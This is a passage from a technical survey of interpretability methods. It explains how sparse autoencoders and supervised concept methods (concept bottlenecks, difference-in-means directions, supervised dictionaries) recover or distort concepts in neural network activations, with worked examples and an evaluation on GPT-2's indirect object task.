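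The collapse therefore comes just after K passes 20, the largest number of features in any sample. A likely explanation is that 30 latents chosen from 8,192 can rebuild almost any activation in 42 dimensions, so training for reconstruction would do little to push the SAE toward the true directions. Spare latents alone can't explain the collapse, because the three-feature samples already had 17 to spare at K = 20, before it happened.

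TopK doesn't always have this difficulty. In the 2025 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues used 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, with exactly 3 in each sample. TopK performed about as well as their method, Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), which recovered nearly all the features. GBA also found that 3 features were active at a time, without taking that number as an input.

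GBA requires the researcher to guess how often each concept occurs, instead of how many concepts each input contains. Chen and colleagues observed that a latent reliably learns a feature when the latent is active about as often as the feature occurs. So GBA divides the latents into groups, gives each group a target frequency, and adjusts the biases during training to bring the latents close to that target. In the 128-feature test, where each feature occurs in about 9% of samples, GBA recovered every feature with targets from 0.1% to 50%, but only 3.9% of the features with targets from 0.1% to 1%. GBA is "tuning-free", as Chen and colleagues call it, only if the range of targets is wide enough.

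The effect of the sparsity rule also depends on the training method. When Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, replacing ReLU with JumpReLU barely changed the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction for L1 and TopK but markedly improved it for GBA. GBA controls how often a latent is active by changing its bias. With ReLU, lowering the bias also shrinks the latent's output, whereas JumpReLU separates how often the latent is active from the size of its output.

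### Absorption

Even with a suitable K, sparsity causes trouble when one concept implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". Let p and q be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose an input about dogs in general has activation p, and an input about poodles has activation p + q, where q represents what distinguishes poodles from other dogs.

The natural dictionary, {p, q}, needs both latents to represent a poodle, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. The dictionary {p, (p + q)/√2} needs only its second latent, for a penalty of about 1.41, just as north-east alone had a lower penalty than east and north together. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, and both have a penalty of 1 on dogs in general. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the dog latent does not activate on poodles, an effect called *feature absorption*.

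An ordinary encoder can compute this code. The dog latent can be the ReLU of (p − q)·a, which equals 1 on dogs in general and 0 on poodles. The poodle latent can be the ReLU of √2 q·a, which equals 0 on dogs in general and 1.41 on poodles.

Changing the sparsity rule doesn't necessarily prevent absorption. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours absorption, because absorption replaces two active latents with one. Under TopK with K = 1, only the absorbing dictionary can rebuild the poodle input exactly, while {p, q} leaves a squared error of 1. With K = 2, both dictionaries can rebuild it exactly.

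Absorption adds no reconstruction error here because q never occurs without p. If q sometimes occurred alone, non-negative latents could not reconstruct it exactly from the absorbing dictionary, because they can't subtract the unwanted p. The lowest possible squared error would be 0.5.

The dog information is still in the activation, since projecting onto p gives 1 on both kinds of input. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a concept can be present even when its latent is inactive, and that removing an absorbing latent can affect more than the property it is named for. In the example, switching off "poodle" also removes "dog".

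Measuring how much latents overlap may not reveal the problem. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) define the *effective interference* between two latents as

Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × average of zᵢzⱼ

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder directions. This correctly ignores overlap between latents that are never active together, since it has no effect on any reconstruction. The absorbing dictionary is such a case. Its directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but their effective interference is zero because the dog latent is silent whenever the poodle latent is active.

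What an SAE learns also depends on the design of its encoder. Costa and Tolooshams analyse SAEs with no biases whose encoders reuse the decoder's directions, and find that training pushes latents that are active together towards perpendicular directions. In the dog example, this encoder design would also prevent absorption in a ReLU SAE, because the dog latent would read p and have the same value on both kinds of input. It wouldn't prevent absorption in a TopK SAE with K = 1, because on a poodle the dog latent's pre-activation would be 1 and the poodle latent's 1.41, so only the poodle latent would stay active.

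### Splitting

Now suppose that the SAE has enough latents to give every breed its own, and that an input about breed i has the activation p + ½qᵢ, where the qᵢ are perpendicular to p and to one another. A dictionary with one dog latent and a separate latent for each qᵢ has an L1 penalty of 1.5 on every such input. A dictionary with one latent along each p + ½qᵢ has a penalty of 1.12 and needs one latent fewer. In this second dictionary, "dog" has no latent of its own and the concept is spread over the breed latents, which is called *feature splitting*. Absorption happens when only some breeds get their own latents and a dog latent remains for the rest.

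The breed latents may be good features for someone studying breeds. But splitting is a problem for someone who is looking for the concept "dog", finds the poodle latent, and mistakes it for the whole concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that switching off one of the latents could then lead that person to underestimate how much the concept matters.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* gives a uniqueness theorem that allows one feature to be split across several directions. The theorem applies when few features are active at once, their directions are almost perpendicular, and features rarely occur together. If a second dictionary also fits the data and meets these conditions, each true feature is approximately a weighted sum of a separate group of that dictionary's directions. The features match one-to-one only if both dictionaries have the same number of features.

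The theorem doesn't cover absorption. It requires that for any two features i and j, the share of inputs containing i that also contain j is far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. With 10,000 features, the share must be far below 1%, but every input that contains the feature "poodle" also contains the feature "dog". Costa and Tolooshams point to later work by Dorrell that explains both splitting and absorption from the conditions for an optimal dictionary under an L1 penalty, without assuming that a true dictionary exists.

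### Hedging

An SAE with too few latents can make the opposite error and merge concepts that tend to occur together, which researchers call *feature hedging*. Suppose half of all inputs are about dogs, half of those are about poodles, and the SAE has one latent. Like most SAEs, it adds a constant vector to every reconstruction. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best direction for the latent is the one along which the data vary most, about 0.79p + 0.62q, where p is the dog direction and q is the poodle direction. The average squared error is then 0.09, compared with 0.19 if the latent points along p.

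The correlation causes the merging. If q instead represented a concept that occurred in a quarter of inputs, independently of dogs, the best direction would be exactly p.

The merged latent matches neither concept. It activates more strongly on poodles than on other dogs, so a researcher who looked only at its strongest activations might call it a poodle latent. Adding a second latent would fix this small example, but a real language model probably has many rare concepts for which an SAE has no latent. Each of these rare concepts could tilt the directions the SAE learns for the more common concepts that occur with it.

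Adding latents to an SAE therefore reduces hedging, because fewer concepts are merged. It can also increase absorption by making room for the specific latents that absorb general ones.

### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE tries to keep the general latents by training dictionaries of several sizes at once. It puts its latents in a fixed order, and the first m of them have to reconstruct the activation on their own, for several values of m:

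loss = sum over m of ‖a − (reconstruction from latents 1 to m)‖² + sparsity penalty

In the dog example, the loss can instead count two reconstructions equally, one from the first latent alone and one from both latents. The first latent is the dog latent, with direction p. On a poodle input, the dictionary {p, q} has a squared error of 1 with one latent and 0 with both, and the L1 norm of its activations is 2. In the absorbing dictionary, the dog latent is inactive on poodles, so the error is 2 with one latent and 0 with both, and the L1 norm is 1.41. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the total reconstruction error but reduces the L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, so the dog latent stays active on poodles unless λ is above about 1.7.

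The assumption is that general concepts belong in the small dictionaries and specific ones in the larger. This arrangement increases the pressure towards hedging. The first latent has to reconstruct dogs and poodles on its own, like the single latent above, so its error falls if its direction tilts from p towards q. Whether it tilts depends on how much weight the small dictionaries have in the loss.

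Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a related design that builds the hierarchy into the encoder, with gates that link parent latents to their children. They caution that a learned hierarchy may not match the structure of language or the way the model computes.

### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence about how language models store hierarchies. Directions for concepts at different levels, such as "dog" and "poodle", tend to be perpendicular, while those at the same level, such as "poodle" and "spaniel", can overlap. The paper calls this *conditional orthogonality*.

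Their MP-SAE adapts an older algorithm called matching pursuit. Instead of computing all the latents at once, it subtracts one feature at a time:

1. Set the residual r equal to the activation a.
2. Find the direction d in the dictionary with the largest product d·r.
3. Give that latent the value d·r, and subtract (d·r)d from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

Suppose the dog direction is perpendicular to the poodle and spaniel directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other. An activation contains "dog" at strength 2 and "poodle" at strength 1. An encoder that projects the activation onto each direction separately would get 2 for dog, 1 for poodle and 0.6 for spaniel, although no spaniel is present. MP-SAE subtracts the dog component and then the poodle component, which leaves a residual of zero, so it doesn't select spaniel. Each step is linear in the residual,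 but the residual depends on the earlier choices, so the encoder as a whole is non-linear and can find features that a single linear map can't.

Costa, Fel and colleagues tested MP-SAE on synthetic data from a tree of concepts, varying the overlap between concepts at the same level. They report that only MP-SAE preserved the relationships both within and between levels, and that existing SAEs, including those with a nested objective like Matryoshka's, failed to capture the hierarchy faithfully. On vision-language models, MP-SAE found features common to images and text, although the two kinds of input seemed to occupy separate parts of activation space.

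After training, a researcher can also change how many steps MP-SAE takes. Each step lowers the squared error by (d·r)², so more steps never make a reconstruction worse, whereas a TopK SAE often gets worse if K changes after training. However, MP-SAE has to compare the residual with the dictionary at every step, while an ordinary encoder makes only one comparison.

Matching pursuit doesn't remove the incentive for absorption. Given the dictionary {p, (p + q)/√2} and a poodle input, it picks the second direction first, because that direction's inner product with the input is 1.41 and p's is only 1. This single step reconstructs the input fully, whereas the dictionary {p, q} requires two. The evidence that MP-SAE learns the right hierarchy therefore comes from experiments, not from a guarantee of the algorithm.

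### Features that last over several tokens

The SAEs described so far treat each token's activation as a separate example, although neighbouring tokens usually share a topic. Temporal SAEs use the difference between information that lasts for many tokens, such as the topic of a paragraph about French politics, and information that changes constantly, such as whether the current word is a verb.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two approaches. The first favours latents that change slowly from token to token, assuming that high-level concepts last longer than details of wording. This could help recover a topic that an ordinary SAE would break into word-specific latents, but it disfavours concepts present for only one token, such as a negation. The second approach splits an activation into the part predictable from the preceding text and the part that is new.

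Slow change isn't a reliable sign of meaning either. A latent that responds to the word "minister" would also change slowly in a text that keeps repeating it. And a predictable feature may still matter, as when a sentence's grammar requires the next verb to be plural. To separate these possibilities, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose independently varying continuity of meaning, word repetition and the amount of new information, and measuring how the features respond.

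## What do supervised methods assume and enforce?

A supervised method starts with a list of concepts and inputs labelled for them, so it doesn't need sparsity to pick out features. Its assumptions depend on how it uses the labels. Some methods, such as probes and difference-in-means directions, use them to look for the concepts in a trained network without changing its weights. Others use them to impose a form on a representation, such as a code with one coordinate reserved for each concept.

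### Reading a frozen model

A *concept activation vector* is the direction that a linear classifier learns from activations labelled for one concept, much like the vector w of a linear probe. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 with a method called TCAV, which also tests whether the concept matters to the network's output. TCAV scores a concept by how much the prediction changes when the activation moves along the vector (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*).

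Suppose an image classifier computes its score for "zebra" as 2a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the two coordinates of an activation. If the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), adding it to the activation raises the score by 2. If the vector for grass is (1, −2), adding any multiple of it leaves the score unchanged, even if a probe can detect grass perfectly.

These methods assume that the network has already learned the concept and stores it along a single direction. Their results also depend on the choice of examples, as the French direction did. If every striped example is an animal, a high TCAV score may reflect animals rather than stripes.

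### Correlated labels

The size of this error is easy to work out for a difference in means. Suppose a network stores two concepts linearly:

a = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂

Here c₁ is 1 if a text mentions a dog and 0 if it doesn't, and c₂ is 1 if the text is set outdoors and 0 if it isn't. The directions u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular and have length one. Of the texts that mention a dog, 80% are set outdoors, compared with 20% of the others. The difference in means for "dog" is then

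mean(a, dog) = u₁ + 0.8u₂

mean(a, no dog) = 0.2u₂

v = u₁ + 0.6u₂

The direction v points 31° away from the true dog direction. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't reduce this angle, because 0.6 is the gap between 80% and 20%.

Testing v as a dog detector may not reveal that it also contains an outdoor component. Projecting activations onto v gives 0 for a text with neither concept, 0.6 for an outdoor text without a dog, 1 for an indoor text with a dog, and 1.6 for an outdoor text with a dog. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 therefore detects dogs perfectly. But adding v to an activation to make the model write about dogs also pushes the text toward outdoor settings.

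A linear probe can avoid this error because u₁ alone separates the two classes. But if noise obscures the dog signal, the outdoor signal becomes useful evidence. When half of all texts mention a dog, 80% of the outdoor texts mention one, so a probe trained to predict dogs also gives some weight to u₂.

Labels for both concepts remove the error. Among outdoor texts, the average activation is u₁ + u₂ with a dog and u₂ without one, so the difference is exactly u₁. The same comparison among indoor texts gives u₁. A linear regression of the activations on both labels uses all the texts and gives u₁ and u₂ together.

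The researcher can also balance the data. Suppose 500 of 1,000 texts have a dog, and 400 of those are set outdoors, compared with 100 of the 500 texts without a dog. Keeping 100 texts of each combination (dog or no dog, outdoors or indoors) makes half of each class outdoor texts, so the difference in means becomes (u₁ + 0.5u₂) − 0.5u₂ = u₁. This discards 600 texts, and it would be impossible if every text with a dog were set outdoors.

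Both remedies require the researcher to know which other concept to label. If 70% of the balanced texts that mention a dog are set in daytime, compared with 50% of those that don't, the dog direction still contains 0.2 of the daytime direction. The remedies also assume that the concepts add without interacting. If the network stores an extra component w whenever a dog is outdoors, the outdoor comparison gives u₁ + w and the indoor comparison gives u₁.

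### Concept bottleneck models

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, a researcher can train the network to compute them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, resized one layer of an image classifier so that it had one neuron per concept, and trained each neuron to predict its concept. The rest of the network has access only to these predictions:

ĉ = g(x)

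ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted concepts, and ŷ is the final prediction. For knee x-rays, the concepts were 10 clinical findings such as bone spurs, and the final prediction was the severity of arthritis. For bird photographs, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour, and the final prediction was one of 200 species.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and fits f to the true concepts. *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. *Joint* training fits both at once by minimising

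loss = prediction loss + λ · concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. The table compares these with a standard network trained without concepts, whose concepts the researchers read with linear probes. The x-ray columns give root mean square errors, with severity graded from 0 to 3, and the bird columns give the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Severity | X-ray concepts | Species | Bird concepts |
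| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard, with probes | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on x-rays, where radiologists use the same findings to assess severity. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard model. On birds, all three bottlenecks were less accurate than the standard network. Linear probes predicted concepts less accurately than the bottlenecks in both tasks, so a network trained for a task may not store experts' concepts in a form that a linear probe can read.

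The form also allows *intervention*. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that neuron's value and let f compute a new grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted findings with their true values, the severity error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting all ten findings worked best with independent training, because f had learned from true concepts. With joint training at λ = 0.01, the x-ray concepts matched the labels so poorly that corrections slightly increased the error.

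An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept, but doesn't predict what would happen if the concept itself changed. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the value of the swelling neuron can make the model's arthritis grade more accurate, but reducing a patient's swelling might do nothing for the arthritis.

A bottleneck can also discard information the task needs. If two species differ only in leg length, and leg length isn't among the 112 attributes, f can't distinguish them even from perfect concept predictions. Koh and colleagues suggest a side channel that lets other information from the image bypass the concepts. But correcting a concept may then have little effect, because the side channel may carry the same information.

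### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Few tasks come with a list of concepts as good as the radiologists'. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write the concepts for image classifiers. With one training example per class, the resulting bottlenecks were 11.7% more accurate than linear probes on a black-box model. With more examples, the two were comparable.

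*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to text. ChatGPT wrote 208 to 476 concepts for each of four datasets, and a second model scored every text for every concept by comparing their embeddings (vectors that represent meaning). The researchers trained a layer to reproduce these scores and then a linear classifier on top of it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on film reviews (SST2), Yelp reviews, news topics (AG News) and encyclopaedia categories (DBpedia).

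| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept layer, original scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concept layer, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Standard fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

The correction explains most of the recovery, and it makes the concept scores harder to trust. ChatGPT wrote a separate list of concepts for each class, and the correction sets a text's score to zero for every concept on another class's list. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about the price gets a zero for it. The corrected scores therefore include information about the text's correct class, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the layer detects "overpriced" any better. Still, human raters gave the corrected neurons an average score of 4.12 out of 5 for how well each concept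 matched the texts that activated its neuron most strongly.

Sun and colleagues also switched off the "overpriced" neuron, which turned 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as saying the place was overpriced. In the remaining 21%, either the language model was wrong or the neuron was responding to something else.

Generating text requires far more concepts than classifying it, so Sun and colleagues added unlabelled neurons alongside the concept-labelled ones in their text generator, which is built on Llama 3 8B. They used only the datasets' classes as concepts, at most 14 at a time. The labelled neurons classified texts with 94.4% to 99.2% accuracy, within 0.6 percentage points of a fine-tuned Llama on every dataset. The generated text was less predictable to a standard language model on three of the four datasets, which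 can indicate less fluent writing, but Sun and colleagues consider the differences too small to matter.

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens. A concept module just before the model's output holds 4% of the parameters. The score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that the concepts don't cover.

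Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on benchmarks. Those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module. A better test is their comparison of smaller models trained with and without the module. The models with it did slightly worse, and the difference didn't grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. These are the company's own figures.

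### Leakage

A bottleneck is supposed to guarantee that the final prediction depends only on the named concepts, but a neuron can predict its concept and still carry other information. Suppose the neuron for "dog" outputs 0.90 for dogs photographed in parks and 0.95 for dogs photographed at home. With a threshold of 0.5, both count as "dog" and the neuron's accuracy is perfect, but the next layer can use the difference to distinguish the two locations.

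A slot can encode information beyond its concept, which researchers call *leakage*. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training loss, which rewards a slot for containing its concept but does not penalize it for containing anything else. In principle, a slot could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss. Leakage makes interventions unreliable. If the dog slot also encodes location, setting it to 0.95 would change the apparent location as well.

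Joint training particularly encourages leakage, because passing extra information through the slots can improve the final prediction. This may explain some of the joint model's advantage over the independent one on birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) reports that neither joint nor sequential training meets the aims set for these models, and suggests that independent training may be the only way to meet them. In the paper's analysis, the parts of an image that each concept depended on didn't seem to correspond to anything meaningful.

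Marconato and colleagues test for leakage with pictures of simple shapes. They use full labels to train a network to predict shape and size, with every shape at the centre of the picture, and then freeze the network. A new classifier receives only the shape and size slots and must predict whether a shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size are irrelevant to that question, so a classifier that does better than chance must be using information about position.

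They define leakage as the improvement in average log-likelihood over the best predictor that sees no slots. If the two corners are equally common, that predictor gives each a probability of 0.5 and has an average log-likelihood of −0.69. If a classifier that sees the slots is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8, its average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the leakage is 0.19. The maximum is 0.69, which occurs when the slots reveal the corner every time.

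### When a slot deserves its name

To say what a slot without leakage should look like, Marconato and colleagues imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept she understands. She turns the "size" knob, the shape in the picture grows, and she watches the slots. She can safely attach the name "size" to a slot if the slot meets two conditions:

1. While size stays fixed, turning the other knobs leaves the slot unchanged.
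2. As size increases, the slot's average value always rises or always falls.

They call a representation that meets both conditions *aligned* with the person's concepts. The first condition, which rules out leakage, is equivalent to the disentanglement that Locatello and colleagues studied, and the second is an extra requirement. For example, a slot that equals 3 for small shapes, 1 for medium ones and 2 for large ones contains only size, but a person who sees it rise from 1 to 2 could easily think the shape had shrunk.

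Some concepts, such as a two-dimensional position, need more than one coordinate. For these, Marconato and colleagues apply the conditions to blocks of coordinates and replace the second condition with a requirement that a person can follow how the block changes. They propose testing this in user studies, because what a person can follow depends on the person. The concepts also vary between people. For example, a doctor may want a slot for "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to most patients.

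Alignment is separate from faithfulness. Alignment compares the extracted concepts with a person's concepts, while faithfulness compares them with the network's own representation.

The definition also suggests why reading a frozen network can take so many labels. Marconato and colleagues estimate that if a network mixes ten independent yes-or-no concepts in a complicated but reversible way, recovering them could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples, one for every combination. If the network is already aligned, the number grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, since changing each concept once shows which slot it belongs to. A probe can avoid needing the larger number if the linear representation hypothesis holds for the concepts in question.

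### Ways to reduce leakage

The simplest remedy is to round each slot to 0 or 1 before the final predictor uses it. The values 0.90 and 0.95 both become 1, so the information about the dog's location is lost. Almudévar and colleagues describe this approach, the *hard* concept bottleneck, as an ad hoc limit on information. Other designs add dependencies between concepts, so that correcting "has wings" can also change "can fly". Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a whole vector to improve accuracy, but a vector can carry more leaked information than a single number.

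Almudévar and colleagues propose adding the missing term to the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the slot z has a target t, which is 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Apart from a constant factor, the extra penalty is

γ(z − t)²

where γ sets its strength. If the slot would otherwise be 2.8 for dogs in parks and 3.4 for dogs at home, the penalty pulls both towards 3. Training also adds random noise to each slot, which hides small remaining differences. The target gives interventions a definite value too, since "dog present" simply means 3. In an ordinary bottleneck classifier, a slot would have to be infinite to express certainty, so researchers usually set it to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training.

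This penalty discourages all variation within a label. If the label says only "arthritis" or "no arthritis", the penalty pulls mild and severe cases to the same value. A person who wants the slot to show severity needs more detailed labels.

GlanceNets, an earlier method by Marconato and colleagues, use an autoencoder trained with some concept labels. Part of its code predicts the answer, and the rest carries whatever else is needed to rebuild the input. To stop leakage on unfamiliar inputs, such as a shape in a corner when all the training shapes were centred, GlanceNets detect these inputs and give no answer. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a fair number of labels and that it aligns the code with the factors behind the data, which may differ from a particular person's concepts.

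Reducing leakage can make predictions worse. If the concept list omits leg length, the model may be able to distinguish two species only through leakage, which a stricter bottleneck would remove.

### A supervised sparse autoencoder

Labels can also determine the form of a code for a frozen model's activations. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) give every concept a fixed block of 10 coordinates. The block contains the same ten learned numbers for every input that has the concept, and all zeros for every other input. The labels therefore determine which coordinates are active, and there is no sparsity penalty.

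There is no encoder either. Training adjusts the numbers in the blocks and a decoder matrix W to minimise

loss = ‖X − W · ReLU(Y)‖

where each column of X is an activation and the matching column of Y is its code. With three concepts and blocks of two, for example, a prompt about a blond woman on a boat might have the code (0.7, 1.2, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.9). The middle block, for "holding a gun", is empty. Every other blond person gets the same 0.7 and 1.2.

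Those numbers never vary, so each block always adds the same vector to the reconstruction, making it a plain sum such as v(blond) + v(boat). Blocks of one coordinate could produce exactly the same sums. El Harzli and colleagues suggest using larger blocks to separate concepts more finely, but in this version larger blocks could help only by making training easier.

The method thus amounts to fitting the activations to all the labels at once. In the dog example, it would recover u₁ and u₂ despite the correlation between them. But it can leave some vectors undetermined. If every prompt names exactly one hair colour and one setting, adding the same vector to every hair colour vector and subtracting it from every setting vector leaves every reconstruction unchanged. Replacing one hair colour with another still gives the same result, because the added vector cancels, but the result of removing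 hair colour altogether depends on which vector was added.

El Harzli and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generates images from text. They wrote about 1,500 prompts that combined hair colours, eye colours, poses, objects and settings, and used the model's internal representations of these prompts as the activations. They left out some combinations, so that certain scenes included people with brown hair and blue eyes but nobody with blond hair and blue eyes. After training, they replaced the brown block with the blond block in the codes for those scenes and generated images from the results. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour was correct in all of them. In other examples, they removed a gun from a person's hand or replaced it with a cup of coffee.

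These results show that the learned vectors work in some new combinations, but the evidence is limited. The researchers judged the images by eye and didn't compare the method with other image editors. They note that hair colour may be an easy concept because a linear function can probably recover it from the prompt representations. The edits also sometimes changed other parts of the image. A comparison with a simpler baseline would have been useful. Swapping the blocks adds v(blond) − v(brown), and a difference in means on balanced prompts might produce much the same edit.

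Without an encoder, the method can't identify which concepts a new activation contains. El Harzli and colleagues describe a version with an encoder but did not train it. That version multiplies the encoder's output by a mask of zeros and ones built from the labels, so using it on a new activation would still require labels for the concepts present.

### A closed list, trusted labels and a fixed form

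All of these methods have a closed vocabulary of concepts. El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover concepts, and even Steerling-8B's 33,000 concepts don't cover everything. An unlisted concept can still affect the results, either by shifting the direction of a concept that occurs with it or by leaking into another concept's slot. Adding unlabeled latents to the code is one way to deal with this.

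Supervised methods also assume that their labels are correct, and the effect of labelling errors depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose half of all texts mention dogs and half of each class is set outdoors. If annotators mislabel a random 10% of texts, the difference in means shrinks to 0.8u₁ but still points in the right direction. If they instead label a fifth of the outdoor texts without dogs as mentioning dogs, it becomes 0.91u₁ + 0.10u₂, which includes some of the outdoor direction. Testing against labels from the same annotators would miss this error because the test labels would contain it too.

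Labels that come from a shortcut are likely to contain systematic errors. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most of its photographs showed, so an unusually coloured crow was still labelled as having black wings. Expert labels are expensive, so language models now often supply labels instead. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that these models can invent irrelevant or imprecise concepts, and that earlier methods don't rigorously measure how uncertain each label is. Label errors also matter for evaluating SAEs, because researchers use supervised dictionaries as a standard for judging them.

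Finally, the researcher fixes the form of a concept before seeing how the network represents it. A concept activation vector represents a concept as one direction, and El Harzli and colleagues' code represents it as one value. If a network stores shades of blond along a curve, the vector can capture only a straight line through them, and the code replaces them with a single value.

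## Do sparse autoencoders recover the concepts that supervision identifies?

Supervised and unsupervised methods both produce directions in the same activation space, so researchers can compare them directly. A fair comparison needs a task with independent evidence about which concepts the model uses. It also has to allow for SAEs that divide those concepts differently.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) computed a supervised feature dictionary for a grammatical task that other researchers had already studied closely. They then judged SAEs against that dictionary.

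### Indirect object identification

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt. The *indirect object* is the name that occurs once (Mary), and the *subject* is the name that occurs twice (John). The *position* is whether the indirect object is the first or second name in the sentence. Changing the opening to "When John and Mary" changes only the position.

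GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, predicts the right name in about 91% of the test prompts. Most of the tests use a more sensitive measure, the *logit difference*, which is the log-probability of the right name (the indirect object) minus that of the wrong one (the subject). It averages about 3.3, so the model typically assigns the right name about 27 times the probability of the wrong one.

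Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this ability to 26 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others pass this information to the name mover heads, shifting their attention away from the repeated name so that they copy the other one. Makelov and colleagues chose their three attributes to match the information that these heads exchange.

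### A dictionary made of averages

For each head, the vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is

u(IO = Mary) = mean(a, IO = Mary) − mean(a)

The first mean covers the prompts in which Mary is the indirect object, and the second covers all prompts. The researchers computed a vector in the same way for every name in each role and for both positions. An activation's reconstruction is then

â = mean(a) + u(IO) + u(S) + u(position)

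This is like an SAE reconstruction with exactly three active latents, except that each vector always has the same strength. That restriction suits attributes that are either present or absent.

Simple averages work here because the attributes vary independently. When attributes tend to occur together, as dogs and outdoor settings did in the earlier example, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors at once by least squares. Including an attribute that no linear probe can detect does little harm, because its vectors shrink towards zero as the number of prompts grows.

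Choosing the wrong attributes does much more harm. The researchers also built a dictionary from the first, second and third names in the sentence. These labels contain all the same information, since they determine the indirect object, the subject and the position, but the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour poorly. Four prompts show why:

| First name | Second name | Third name | Position of the indirect object |
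| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary | John | John | First |
| John | Mary | Mary | First |
| John | Mary | John | Second |
| Mary | John | Mary | Second |

Mary and John each appear once in every column of the top two rows, and the same is true of the bottom two. If a reconstruction is a sum of one vector per column, its average over the top two rows must equal its average over the bottom two, whatever the vectors are. The dictionary therefore cannot consistently represent position, one of the main things the heads pass on.

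Another alternative, which used a separate vector for each name in each position (such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first"), worked well. Its reconstructions were almost identical to those of the original dictionary. More than one set of attributes can succeed, though a set that seems natural to a person can also fail.

### Sufficiency and necessity

A *sufficiency* test replaces the activations of a group of heads with their reconstructions and runs the rest of the model. The score is the new logit difference divided by the original. If the difference falls from 3.3 to 3.0, the score is 0.91.

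A *necessity* test checks whether the reconstruction has left out anything the task needs. It replaces each activation with

mean(a) + (a − â)

which removes the reconstruction and keeps only its error. If the error still contains the names, the model can still do the task. The researchers compare the result with replacing the activation by mean(a), which removes everything specific to the prompt. Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 normally, 1.3 with the mean alone, and 1.5 with the mean plus the error. The error has restored 0.2 of the 2.0 that was lost, so the necessity score is 0.9.

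The supervised dictionary did well on both tests, as did standard SAEs (those with ReLU and an L1 penalty) trained on prompts from the task. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did not.

Neither test provides much evidence about individual latents. An SAE with a separate latent for each of the roughly 93,000 combinations of names and position could pass both without having any latent for Mary.

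### Changing one attribute at a time

The *sparse control* test is about individual features. To change the indirect object from Mary to Alice, the supervised method subtracts Mary's vector and adds Alice's:

a − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = Alice)

The researchers then run a prompt that has Alice in Mary's place and copy its activation into the model. The edit counts as accurate if it leads to the same next-token prediction as the copied activation.

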